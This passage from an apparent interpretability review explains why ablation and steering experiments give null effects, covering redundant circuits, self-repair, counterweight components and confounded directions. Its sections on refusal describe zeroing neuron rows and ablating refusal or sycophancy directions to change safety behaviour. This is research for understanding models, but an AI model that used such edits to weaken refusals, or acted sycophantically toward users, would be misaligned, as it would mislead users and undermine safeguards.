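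When all three units are on, removing any one of them changes nothing in either circuit. Removing both A and B still changes nothing in the first circuit, but in the second it switches off only the first output. Removing B and C from the second circuit switches off only the second output. Each pair of units in the second circuit has its own function, which ablating one unit at a time would not reveal.

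### A function with no necessary brain area

Degeneracy in the brain means that different systems can perform the same task. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that if two systems can each perform a task, damage to either one leaves the other intact, so neither is necessary. Imaging may show one system in some people and the other in the rest. For some functions, there may therefore be no brain area that is both necessary and sufficient. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, explain that degeneracy forced researchers to revise their plan for finding the brain areas for a task. Researchers had hoped to use lesions to identify the necessary areas and imaging to identify the sufficient ones.

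If the argument is right, losing both of two systems that can do the same task should lower performance by more than the sum of the drops from losing each one alone. Sajid and colleagues call this a superadditive effect. Suppose each system succeeds on 90% of attempts, independently of the other, and the person succeeds if either system does. The success rate is 99% with both systems intact, 90% with one, and zero with neither. Losing either system alone therefore lowers the rate by 9 percentage points, for a sum of 18, while losing both lowers it by 99.

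Superadditive damage is evidence of redundancy in the broad sense, but it doesn't show degeneracy. Two identical copies or one mechanism with spare capacity, like the earlier example that supported perfect performance until half of it was gone, would also produce it. To establish degeneracy, researchers also have to find a situation in which the two systems behave differently.

Genon and colleagues describe a possible example from human memory. People can remember a pair of items by merging them into a single unit or by recalling each item, and recalling each item is more likely to involve the hippocampus. Damage to the hippocampus might then have little effect on how well people remember the pair if they merge the items.

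Price and Friston's argument shows only that a function may have no necessary area. If both systems pass their results through the same later stage, that stage is necessary. A substitute can also be imperfect. The monkey that lost all of area MT on one side could still judge motion, but never as well as before.

### Many settings, one rhythm

A small group of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of one of its circuits, which produces a regular rhythm. They varied the strength of seven synapses and the properties of three types of neuron, then checked each version against 15 criteria taken from recordings of real animals. About 2%, or roughly 400,000, met all 15. Paclet and Duprat report that the synaptic strengths in these circuits covered a hundredfold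 range.

In *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021) report that the properties of these neurons also differ two- to threefold between real animals, even though their circuits function consistently.

A task can have many solutions even if each one is fragile, so changing just one of these properties could still stop an animal's rhythm. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 16. Strengths of 2 and 8 work, and so do 8 and 2. If an experimenter raises the first strength from 2 to 8 and leaves the second at 8, the product is 64 and the rhythm fails. Averaging the two working circuits gives strengths of 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so the rhythm fails then too.

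Similarly, two language models trained separately might perform the same task with different components, and each might depend heavily on its own. An ablation could then have a large effect in one model and none in the other, and both results could be correct. Differences between models are therefore weak evidence about whether a single model contains a backup component.

Circuits that produce the same rhythm may also respond differently to stress. Mizusaki and O'Donnell note that individual animals can differ in their sensitivity to temperature, acidity and chemicals that regulate neurons. Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit under only one condition, so their study could not reveal such differences.

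In 2021, Powell and colleagues compared two ways of starting a rhythm in a second circuit of the crab's stomach, as Paclet and Duprat describe. Stimulating a neuron and applying a small protein produce similar rhythms through different mechanisms. Adding a hormone made the rhythms diverge, although it acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. A signal from a sensory nerve affected both rhythms similarly, so the two mechanisms would have looked interchangeable if the researchers had tried only that signal.

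### Different circuits for the same skill

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for copying circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. The researchers ran three searches in each model for each of five token sets, four from different frequency bands and one mixed set as a control, which gave 75 circuits. Each search replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its value on an altered input and dropped the connection if the output barely changed.

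The circuits differed considerably. Their average overlap, by Hanna and colleagues' measure, ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across models. At 0.37, two circuits of equal size share about 54% of their connections. But frequency explained little of the difference. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 0.385 on average, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

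The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. The researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialized, they should have helped mainly in the condition where they were found. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in that condition and by 73 points in the others. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain in the original one. Connections found in at least three conditions were enough to recover essentially all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest.

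This null result is fairly informative because the researchers checked what their test could detect. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the same methods detected the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their finding to degeneracy in biology. Strict redundancy may be a closer match, since degenerate parts should behave differently in some conditions and these circuits did much the same thing in every condition, with one exception. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens scored 92% on common ones, while circuits found with common tokens scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the first group being larger.

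However, the models do not seem to contain a complete spare circuit for copying. When the researchers disrupted one whole circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. A complete spare would have kept the model copying. The interchangeable parts are more likely to be connections around a core that all the circuits need.

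### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one experiment, Yavuz asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To reach the answer, Scar, the model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer is Simba into the harder question.

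Copying the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. A few of the selected neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each reverse the preference alone. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

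Separate subsets were more common when the model initially had a weak preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a stronger one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so this finding is exploratory.

This could happen simply because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference away from Scar by one unit. If the model initially prefers Scar by 4 units, any five neurons reverse the preference, and the group of 12 contains two separate sets of five. If it prefers Scar by 8 units, reversing the preference takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. The number of separate subsets can therefore depend on the model's confidence even if the mechanism is the same.

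The model has redundant ways to produce Simba, but this isn't evidence of a spare mechanism for answering Scar. Changing either subset is enough to lose the answer Scar, so that answer depends on both subsets keeping their normal values.

In another experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the other. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other questions had almost no effect.

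Zero ablation and resampling gave different results because the neurons' activations were nearly constant. They had a typical size of 2.53 and usually differed by only about 0.12 from one question to another. Zero ablation removed this signal, which the model relied on, whereas resampling put almost the same signal back. The null result from resampling therefore shows that the neurons carried little information about which question the model was answering, but not that the model could do without them.

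### Two ways to make a model refuse

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, made models refuse harmful requests by removing neuron rows. A neuron row is the set of weights that produces one output of a matrix in the model. They used layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients to estimate which rows contributed most to the model complying with such requests, then set the highest-ranked rows to zero.

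Both methods worked. Before the change, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 49% of requests in any harmful category. Afterward, it refused 82–95% of requests involving hate or crime and at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Across the four models tested, only 3–6% of the combined rows in the two methods' top 1% sets appeared in both. For sets of equal size, this means each method shared about 6–11% of its top rows with the other.

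The refusal rate depended on which rows the researchers removed. It was 81% for hate and 93% for crime when they removed the rows chosen by relevance propagation, but 27% and 26% when they removed the same number of random rows from each layer.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is located in a redundant part of the model, although they did not test whether any set of rows was necessary. Their result has the same structure as Yavuz's. The removed rows supported compliance, and removing either set was enough to stop it. This shows that there are several ways to make the model refuse, but not that it has spare mechanisms for refusing or complying. The rows shared by both methods might also account for part of the effect, which the researchers could check by removing only the rows unique to each method.

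Some evidence suggests that the two sets are degenerate rather than interchangeable. They had similar effects on hate and crime, but their side effects differed for requests about adult content. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rows chosen by relevance propagation, but not those chosen by integrated gradients, could produce useful levels of refusal for these requests without also making the model refuse more than 10% of harmless ones.

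### What each kind of redundancy predicts

Suppose that removing a feature has no effect and that the intervention itself worked. The three possible explanations make different predictions about further ablations:

| Status of the feature | Remove it with the right group | Remove it alone in other contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Causally irrelevant | Adds nothing to the damage | No change |
| Strictly redundant | Behavior fails | No change while a copy still works |
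| Degenerate | Behavior fails | Behavior changes in some contexts |

In *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), ablating a single attention head stopped having an effect as copying became more robust. Shortly after the smallest Pythia model tested had learned to copy, two heads were each necessary for copying. One attends to the previous token, and the other uses this information to find an earlier match and copy what came next. By the end of training, removing any one head from the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters left accuracy at 0.95.

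Removing several heads together still destroyed the skill. The smallest group whose removal destroyed it grew from one or two heads in small models or early in training to three in large models late in training. Dong changed both model size and training time, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

The size of this group limits the number of separate routes, which are sets of heads that can each perform the skill and have no heads in common. If there are three separate routes of two heads each, an experimenter has to remove at least one head from every route, so the smallest group has three heads. If all the routes shared a head, removing that one would be enough. A smallest group of three therefore means that the model has at most three separate routes. Dong describes the heads as interchangeable copies, but ablations on one skill cannot rule out that they do different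 things for other skills.

The effect of the neurons Yavuz selected depended heavily on the question. On Yavuz's scale, an effect of 1 is just enough to cancel the model's preference for the correct answer. In the three models, the groups of 12 neurons had median effects between 1.5 and 1.9 on the questions they were selected for, but between 0.09 and 0.18 on other questions of the same kind. A researcher who tested the *Lion King* neurons only on a question about the Eiffel Tower could easily have reported a null effect.

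## Self-repair and resistance to intervention

Later layers of a transformer can offset part of the damage from an ablation within the same run. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

Researchers measure self-repair using logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, they can calculate how much each component adds to a logit, which they call its direct effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have restored 0.3.

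### Three name movers and eight backups

The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how it performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work in three steps:

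1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Other heads use this information to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The three name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each of the three heads with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name to copy. They expected the model to fail, but the margin, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later reported that removing the three heads lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, so "Mary" went from about 13 times as likely as "John" to about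 10 times as likely. An experimenter who recorded only which name the model preferred would probably have reported a null effect.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that affected the output most after the removal. They chose eight and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the original three, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

The model can compensate within one run as follows:

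1. The experimenter replaces the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9, so the stream that enters layer 10 no longer carries a strong signal for "Mary".
2. Heads in layers 10 and 11 compute their attention from the altered stream. Some now copy "Mary" more strongly than before.
3. Other heads normally lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict. With less of a prediction to oppose, they lower it less.
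4. The final logits add up all these contributions, so most of the margin survives.

Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond in this way. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so they read the stream before either head writes to it, and 10.0 is in a later layer. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the removal, not by how much that effect had grown.

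As a group, though, the backups do respond. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. Holding the eight backups at their normal outputs during the removal lowered the margin by another 0.57. Doing the same with eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this varied so much between sets that the comparison is not decisive. Holding eight heads that the researchers selected with a new method based on repeated ablation lowered it by 0.90, so the original list probably misses some of the heads that compensate.

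Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Redundancy in the broad sense predicts this superadditive pattern.

### The Hydra effect and opposing components

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair can occur without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on factual prompts such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

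"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when the researchers ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than removing the layer's direct effect alone would have done. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, since later layers might also depend on the ablated layer.

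McGrath and colleagues also noticed that late MLP layers compensate in a different way. These layers normally push the top answer down, and after an ablation they push it down less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a similar mechanism in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict that "All's fair in love and" will continue with "love", the head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the task with Mary and John, the head lowers the logit for "Mary" because the name movers have raised it. Without the name movers, the head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this head and a similar one, which work differently from the backups, account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed.

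A later component can hide an earlier one's contribution by opposing it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They found individual neurons that work like this. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

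Some self-repair happens without any component responding to the intervention. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called layer normalization divides the final stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For example, if the correct token's logit is 10 and a head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. If the remaining contributions then grow by 2%, the logit ends up at 9.69. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

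"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" concludes that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. For the same head, self-repair could restore almost none of the head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another.

They also proposed that backups might exist because several heads can do the same job. On this account, the earliest head does the job and leaves a signal that it is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names.

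### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the components that seem to compensate already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, with a constant strength, and an ablation only reduces what they oppose. Earlier researchers could not distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because they compared the model only with and without the component.

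The researchers therefore changed a component's activity in graded steps. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail, and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, they identified one or two neurons, the core, that account for much of the verdict. Setting the core to the values it takes on the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

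The dose, λ, describes where an intervention puts the core between its values on the two statements. If a is its normal value, a' its value on the partner statement, and v the value that the experimenter gives it, then

λ = 2(m − v) / (a' − a), where m = (a + a') / 2

A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the partner's value. Take the values from the earlier comparison of ablation methods, with a neuron at 6 on a true statement and at 2 on its false partner. The same interventions then have these doses:

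| Intervention | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Set to the average, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to zero | −2 | +2 |
| Subtract 4 | −1 | +3 |
| Replace with 2 or 6 at random | −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 |

On the true statement, setting this neuron to zero pushes it past its partner's value. On the false statement, zero is further from the midpoint than the neuron's normal value, so the ablation strengthens the signal for "false". Averaging the results over both kinds of statement could hide these opposite effects. Even mean ablation can miss the midpoint, because it uses one average for pairs with different midpoints. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it produced doses as extreme as 5.1.

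They then measured how much other directions contribute to the verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced a direction's value with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive contribution, E, supports the verdict, and a negative one opposes it. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which supports the verdict less when the core supports it more. If γ is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

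One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has an "own" value of −1.78 on true statements and a γ of −1.16. Its contribution is −2.94 in the intact model, −1.78 at a dose of 0, and −0.62 at a dose of −1. All three contributions count against the correct verdict, but someone who compared only the intact model with the dose of −1 would see a rise of 2.32 and might mistake it for self-repair.

### Testing the law

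Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions to test by looking for words related to truth or falsity among the tokens that each direction promotes or suppresses. The core could influence 81 of these directions. The researchers count 68 of the 81 as following the law because their γ differed reliably from zero, and these consist of 52 counterweights and 16 relays. But this test shows only that a direction responds to the core, not that the response is linear.

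A test on doses left out of the fit gives better evidence about the shape. The researchers fitted lines to the results at +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical prediction was wrong by 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The true responses are slightly curved, though. Joining the measured points on either side of each new dose gave predictions with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error.

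The account also held in a test on the circuit for Mary and John. The researchers swapped the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 between sentences in which the two names trade places. Of the ten heads in the circuit that could respond, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, which suppresses copying, had a γ of −0.89, seven times the magnitude of the next largest.

Ahmad and colleagues state several limits. Their main experiments cover one task, at the single token where the model gives its verdict. The law holds only between doses of +1 and −1, because the responses level off beyond full reversal. The unseen doses lay between the doses used for fitting, so the test shows that the responses are smooth but does not favor a straight line over other smooth curves. They also do not rule out that some components inactive in the intact model start to contribute after an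 ablation.

### Counterweights and dormant backups at partial doses

A counterweight and a dormant backup can look identical in an ordinary ablation and still respond differently to a partial dose. In this example, both contributions rise by 1 between the intact model and full reversal:

| Dose | Counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −0.5 | Backup that switches on below a dose of −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
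| +1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| +½ | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | +0.25 | 1 |
| −1 | +0.50 | 1 |

The counterweight's contribution changes by the same amount at every step, while the backup's changes all at once. They also differ in the intact model, where removing the counterweight would raise the margin by 0.5 and removing the dormant backup would leave it unchanged.

The smooth responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured favor counterweights, but they are averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a neuron switched on suddenly at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average response would still be a straight line. Plotting the responses for individual pairs would show whether they are smooth or sudden.

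Another weakness of the name-mover experiment as a test for dormant backups is that it never silences the name movers. At a dose of −1 they write "John" as strongly as they normally write "Mary", and at 0 they write a mixture of the two. A backup that becomes active only when no name has been written could stay inactive at every dose. This may be one reason the backups responded so weakly. Six of the original eight were in layers that could respond. Four of those had γ between −0.02 and −0.13, and the other two had γ too small to distinguish from zero. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups grew by 1.11. The numbers are only loosely comparable, because the two studies used different measures and Gong and colleagues also removed head 10.0.

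The backups contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they are not dormant, and on balance they support the correct answer. They are counterweights only in that they contribute less when the name movers contribute more, and most people would still call them backups.

This distinction affects how to interpret a null effect. If there is a dormant backup, the ablated feature was producing the behavior and another component took over, as in the earlier circuit where B is active only when A is silent. If a counterweight cancels the feature completely, the feature's net effect on the output was already zero, as in the earlier circuit Y = U + A − B, where B copies A. The feature is causally relevant in both cases, but only the dormant backup shows that the model has a second way to produce the behavior.

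Steering may meet a different kind of resistance. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note that models usually keep writing coherent text despite disturbances to their activations. They found basins (regions of activation space that correspond to particular features) along steering directions, and report that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. Steering between languages worked better when they adjusted the strength to move activations between basins than when they kept it fixed.

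If later layers pull a slightly displaced activation back to where it was, steering will have little effect until it is strong enough to push the activation into the next basin. This would fit the sudden language switch in Qwen3-4B.

### Returning to the topic

Models can also recover over the course of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models for practical explanations, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them toward an unrelated topic at every token. Another language model divided each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each SAE unit so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

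In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening a unit for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

When steered with SAE units, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered successfully in less than 1% of responses. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so restarting was not just a default behavior. Recovery also occurred when the steering directions came from Wikipedia articles instead of SAE units, at a rate of 3.6%, though from only 278 responses.

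Recovery was most common when the steering was slightly weaker than the researchers normally used. Even weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive or incoherent for the model to recover.

To find SAE units involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared SAE activity on answers that matched their questions with activity on answers shuffled between questions. They identified 26 units. Setting these to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random units with similar activity did not reduce either rate. The 26 units therefore seem to contribute to recovery, but most recovery continues without them.

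About half of the units were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones, so the units are not simply detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 units reduced successful recoveries only from about 12 of 239 responses to 9 of 238. The researchers report that the ablation worked on these questions, but the difference is too small to confirm the effect.

### What triggers the recovery

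Reading off-topic text is enough to make a model restart its answer, so the model doesn't need to detect the interference with its activations. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers as if it had just written them, this time without steering. The model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer. Continued steering makes recovery harder. With steering on throughout, the model started again in 2–3% of cases for the same questions, and only about half of the corrections helped.

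Here, the text already written helps the model abandon the behavior that steering produced, whereas in the earlier example it preserved a refusal after an ablation.

The researchers then asked why the model stays on topic after a correction. They compared the quality of steered text in three conditions, using 447 cases of recovery:

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
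| On-topic text of similar length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text helps, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may be especially helpful, or that the act of correcting activates some other mechanism in the model. Selection could also explain part of the remaining improvement, because a case counts as a recovery only if the later attempt is better than the first. The researchers therefore included the model's own corrections only when they led to a better attempt, but did not filter the continuations after the supplied text in this way.

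### A null effect in the final answer

If a researcher scores only the final answer, a recovery can look like a null effect. Steering may change hundreds of words before the model corrects itself and answers, but those words are not scored. A similar problem could arise with models that reason at length before they answer, since they often correct themselves along the way. McKenzie and colleagues did not test any models trained to reason at length.

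At the measured recovery rates, recovery alone could not hide a strong effect on average. If steering derails 70 of 100 answers and the model recovers in four of them, 66 are still wrong. Recovery is a bigger problem when conclusions are based on a few examples or when the prompt encourages the model to recover. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it started again in 31.7% of responses and improved its answer in 14.8%. Such an instruction could therefore make a feature seem less influential than it is.

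The true rate of recovery may also be higher, because the judge counted only explicit restarts, and a model can return to the topic without comment. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models react to text that someone else inserted into their answers, calls this silent drift. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 out of 10 to responses that this judge had rated at least 8 for recovery.

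Scoring each section of an answer separately would reveal both kinds of recovery without requiring a judge to recognize them. In the probability example, steering seems to have done limited damage if only the final attempt is scored, but it completely derailed the first attempt.

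## Null effects caused by the intervention or the measurement

A faulty intervention or an insensitive measure can produce a null effect even though the model uses the concept and nothing inside it compensates.

### A probe that reads the wrong copy

An early example comes from BERT, a language model released in 2018. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) studied ambiguous sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", in which either child may have the telescope. They trained a probe to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's activations. Then they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other structure, and checked whether BERT's answer to "Who had the telescope?" also changed.

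In 2021, members of the same group had found no such effect in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. They later suggested that the probe and the model might be using different copies of the same information, as in Jiang's toy case. Suppose each copy is 1 for one interpretation of the sentence and −1 for the other. If the activation is (1, 1) and the probe uses only the second copy, adjusting the activation until the probe's output changes gives (1, −1). The first copy is unchanged, so a model that uses only that copy gives the same answer as before.

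Tucker and colleagues addressed this problem by hiding a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step. A probe that relies on one copy fails whenever that copy is hidden, so it learns to use both. Adjusting the activation through this dropout probe gives (−1, −1), and the model's answer changes. Jiang's repeated deletions address the same problem by removing one copy after another.

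BERT seems to duplicate this information. Tucker and colleagues estimated how much its activations reveal about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the question-answering model, the first half of the activation carried 2.7 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while the second half and the whole activation each carried 2.8. So the two halves contain nearly the same information about depth.

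Ordinary probes had small or noisy effects on the question-answering model, while dropout probes had larger effects on all three types of ambiguous sentence. Part of the earlier null result came from training the 2021 probes for at most 30 passes through the data instead of 100, which shrank the effect. Dropout also made the probes worse at recovering grammar by the usual measures, so a researcher who picked the most accurate probe would have picked a worse one for intervening.

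### Directions that detect and steer but do not silence

A direction can also mix the concept with something that merely accompanies it. In 2026, a researcher tested whether the same direction could detect a behavior, steer it, and silence it through directional ablation. The behaviors were refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some directions that detected and steered a behavior well did not silence it. In a Gemma-2 model, ablating the difference between the average activations of the two groups raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while ablating a classifier's direction lowered them. In a Llama-3 model, ablating the difference of averages suppressed sycophancy, but ablating the classifier's direction had no effect on it.

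The proposed explanation is a confound. Suppose the harmful prompts used to find a refusal direction are also more formal than the harmless ones. Let the first coordinate be harmfulness, which affects whether the model refuses, and the second be formality, which does not. If the harmful prompts average (1, 3) and the harmless ones (0, 0), the difference scaled to length one is v = (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly formality.

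This direction separates the two groups easily. It also works for steering, since subtracting 3.2v lowers harmfulness by 1. But an informal harmful prompt at (1, 0) has a coordinate of only 0.32 along v, so ablation subtracts 0.32v and leaves (0.9, −0.3). Harmfulness has fallen by a tenth, and the model still refuses. A researcher can compensate for a badly aimed direction by steering more strongly, but can't strengthen an ablation in the same way, because the activation determines how much is removed. The null result also depends on the test prompts, since the same ablation would have reduced both coordinates to 0 on a formal harmful prompt at (1, 3).

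To check for a confound, researchers can remove the main way prompts of the same class differ, recompute the direction, and compare it with the original. In the Gemma-2 model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.54, and ablating the corrected one lowered refusals by 17 points. But the correction slightly weakened the direction in a model where confounds were small. Testing directions from two methods is a reasonable precaution.

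A direction may also correspond to a narrower concept than its label suggests. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions controlling safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct do not fully cover refusal in general contexts. A researcher who ablates such a direction and then tests whether a character in a story can still turn down an invitation could easily get a null effect.

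### Features that respond to a concept without promoting it

The texts that researchers use to label an SAE unit don't show what the unit does to the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. They score each unit for both roles, starting from the 20 tokens its direction most promotes when converted directly into logits.

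The input score is the share of the unit's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strengthen the unit by ten times the highest activation on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) × p

compared with the model without steering. A high score means that strengthening the unit makes the model likely to write a token that the unit appears to represent.

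In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, few units had both high input scores and high output scores. Units in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. One unit in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", a word that often follows "primary". Steering with a unit in layer 22 that had an output score of 0.81 made the model write coherently about hair.

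The "primary" unit does have a causal effect. It seems to represent the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict what usually follows. An experimenter who counted how often the steered model wrote "primary" would miss the change in the next word and report a null effect.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding units with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times as effective, but some of that gain has other causes. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the published score for SAEs at layer 20 was 0.191, and theirs after filtering was 0.546. Their own run without filtering scored 0.293, so the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20, and by only 1.2 at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). Testing a unit's output score is still a useful check before concluding that a concept has no effect, because it takes a single run of the model.

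Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gives another example of a label that failed to predict the effect. The company steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the model's answers to questions about politics and social bias. Within the range of strengths that left general ability mostly intact, a feature for concern about immigration changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 3.9%, while a feature for opposition to abortion changed it by 21.6%. Testing only the immigration feature would have suggested that these answers were hard to influence.

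When an SAE splits a concept across several units, standard selection methods can miss effective ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked units by how differently they behave on examples with and without the target behavior, kept the top 50, and drew another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of these mixed sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the top 100 did.

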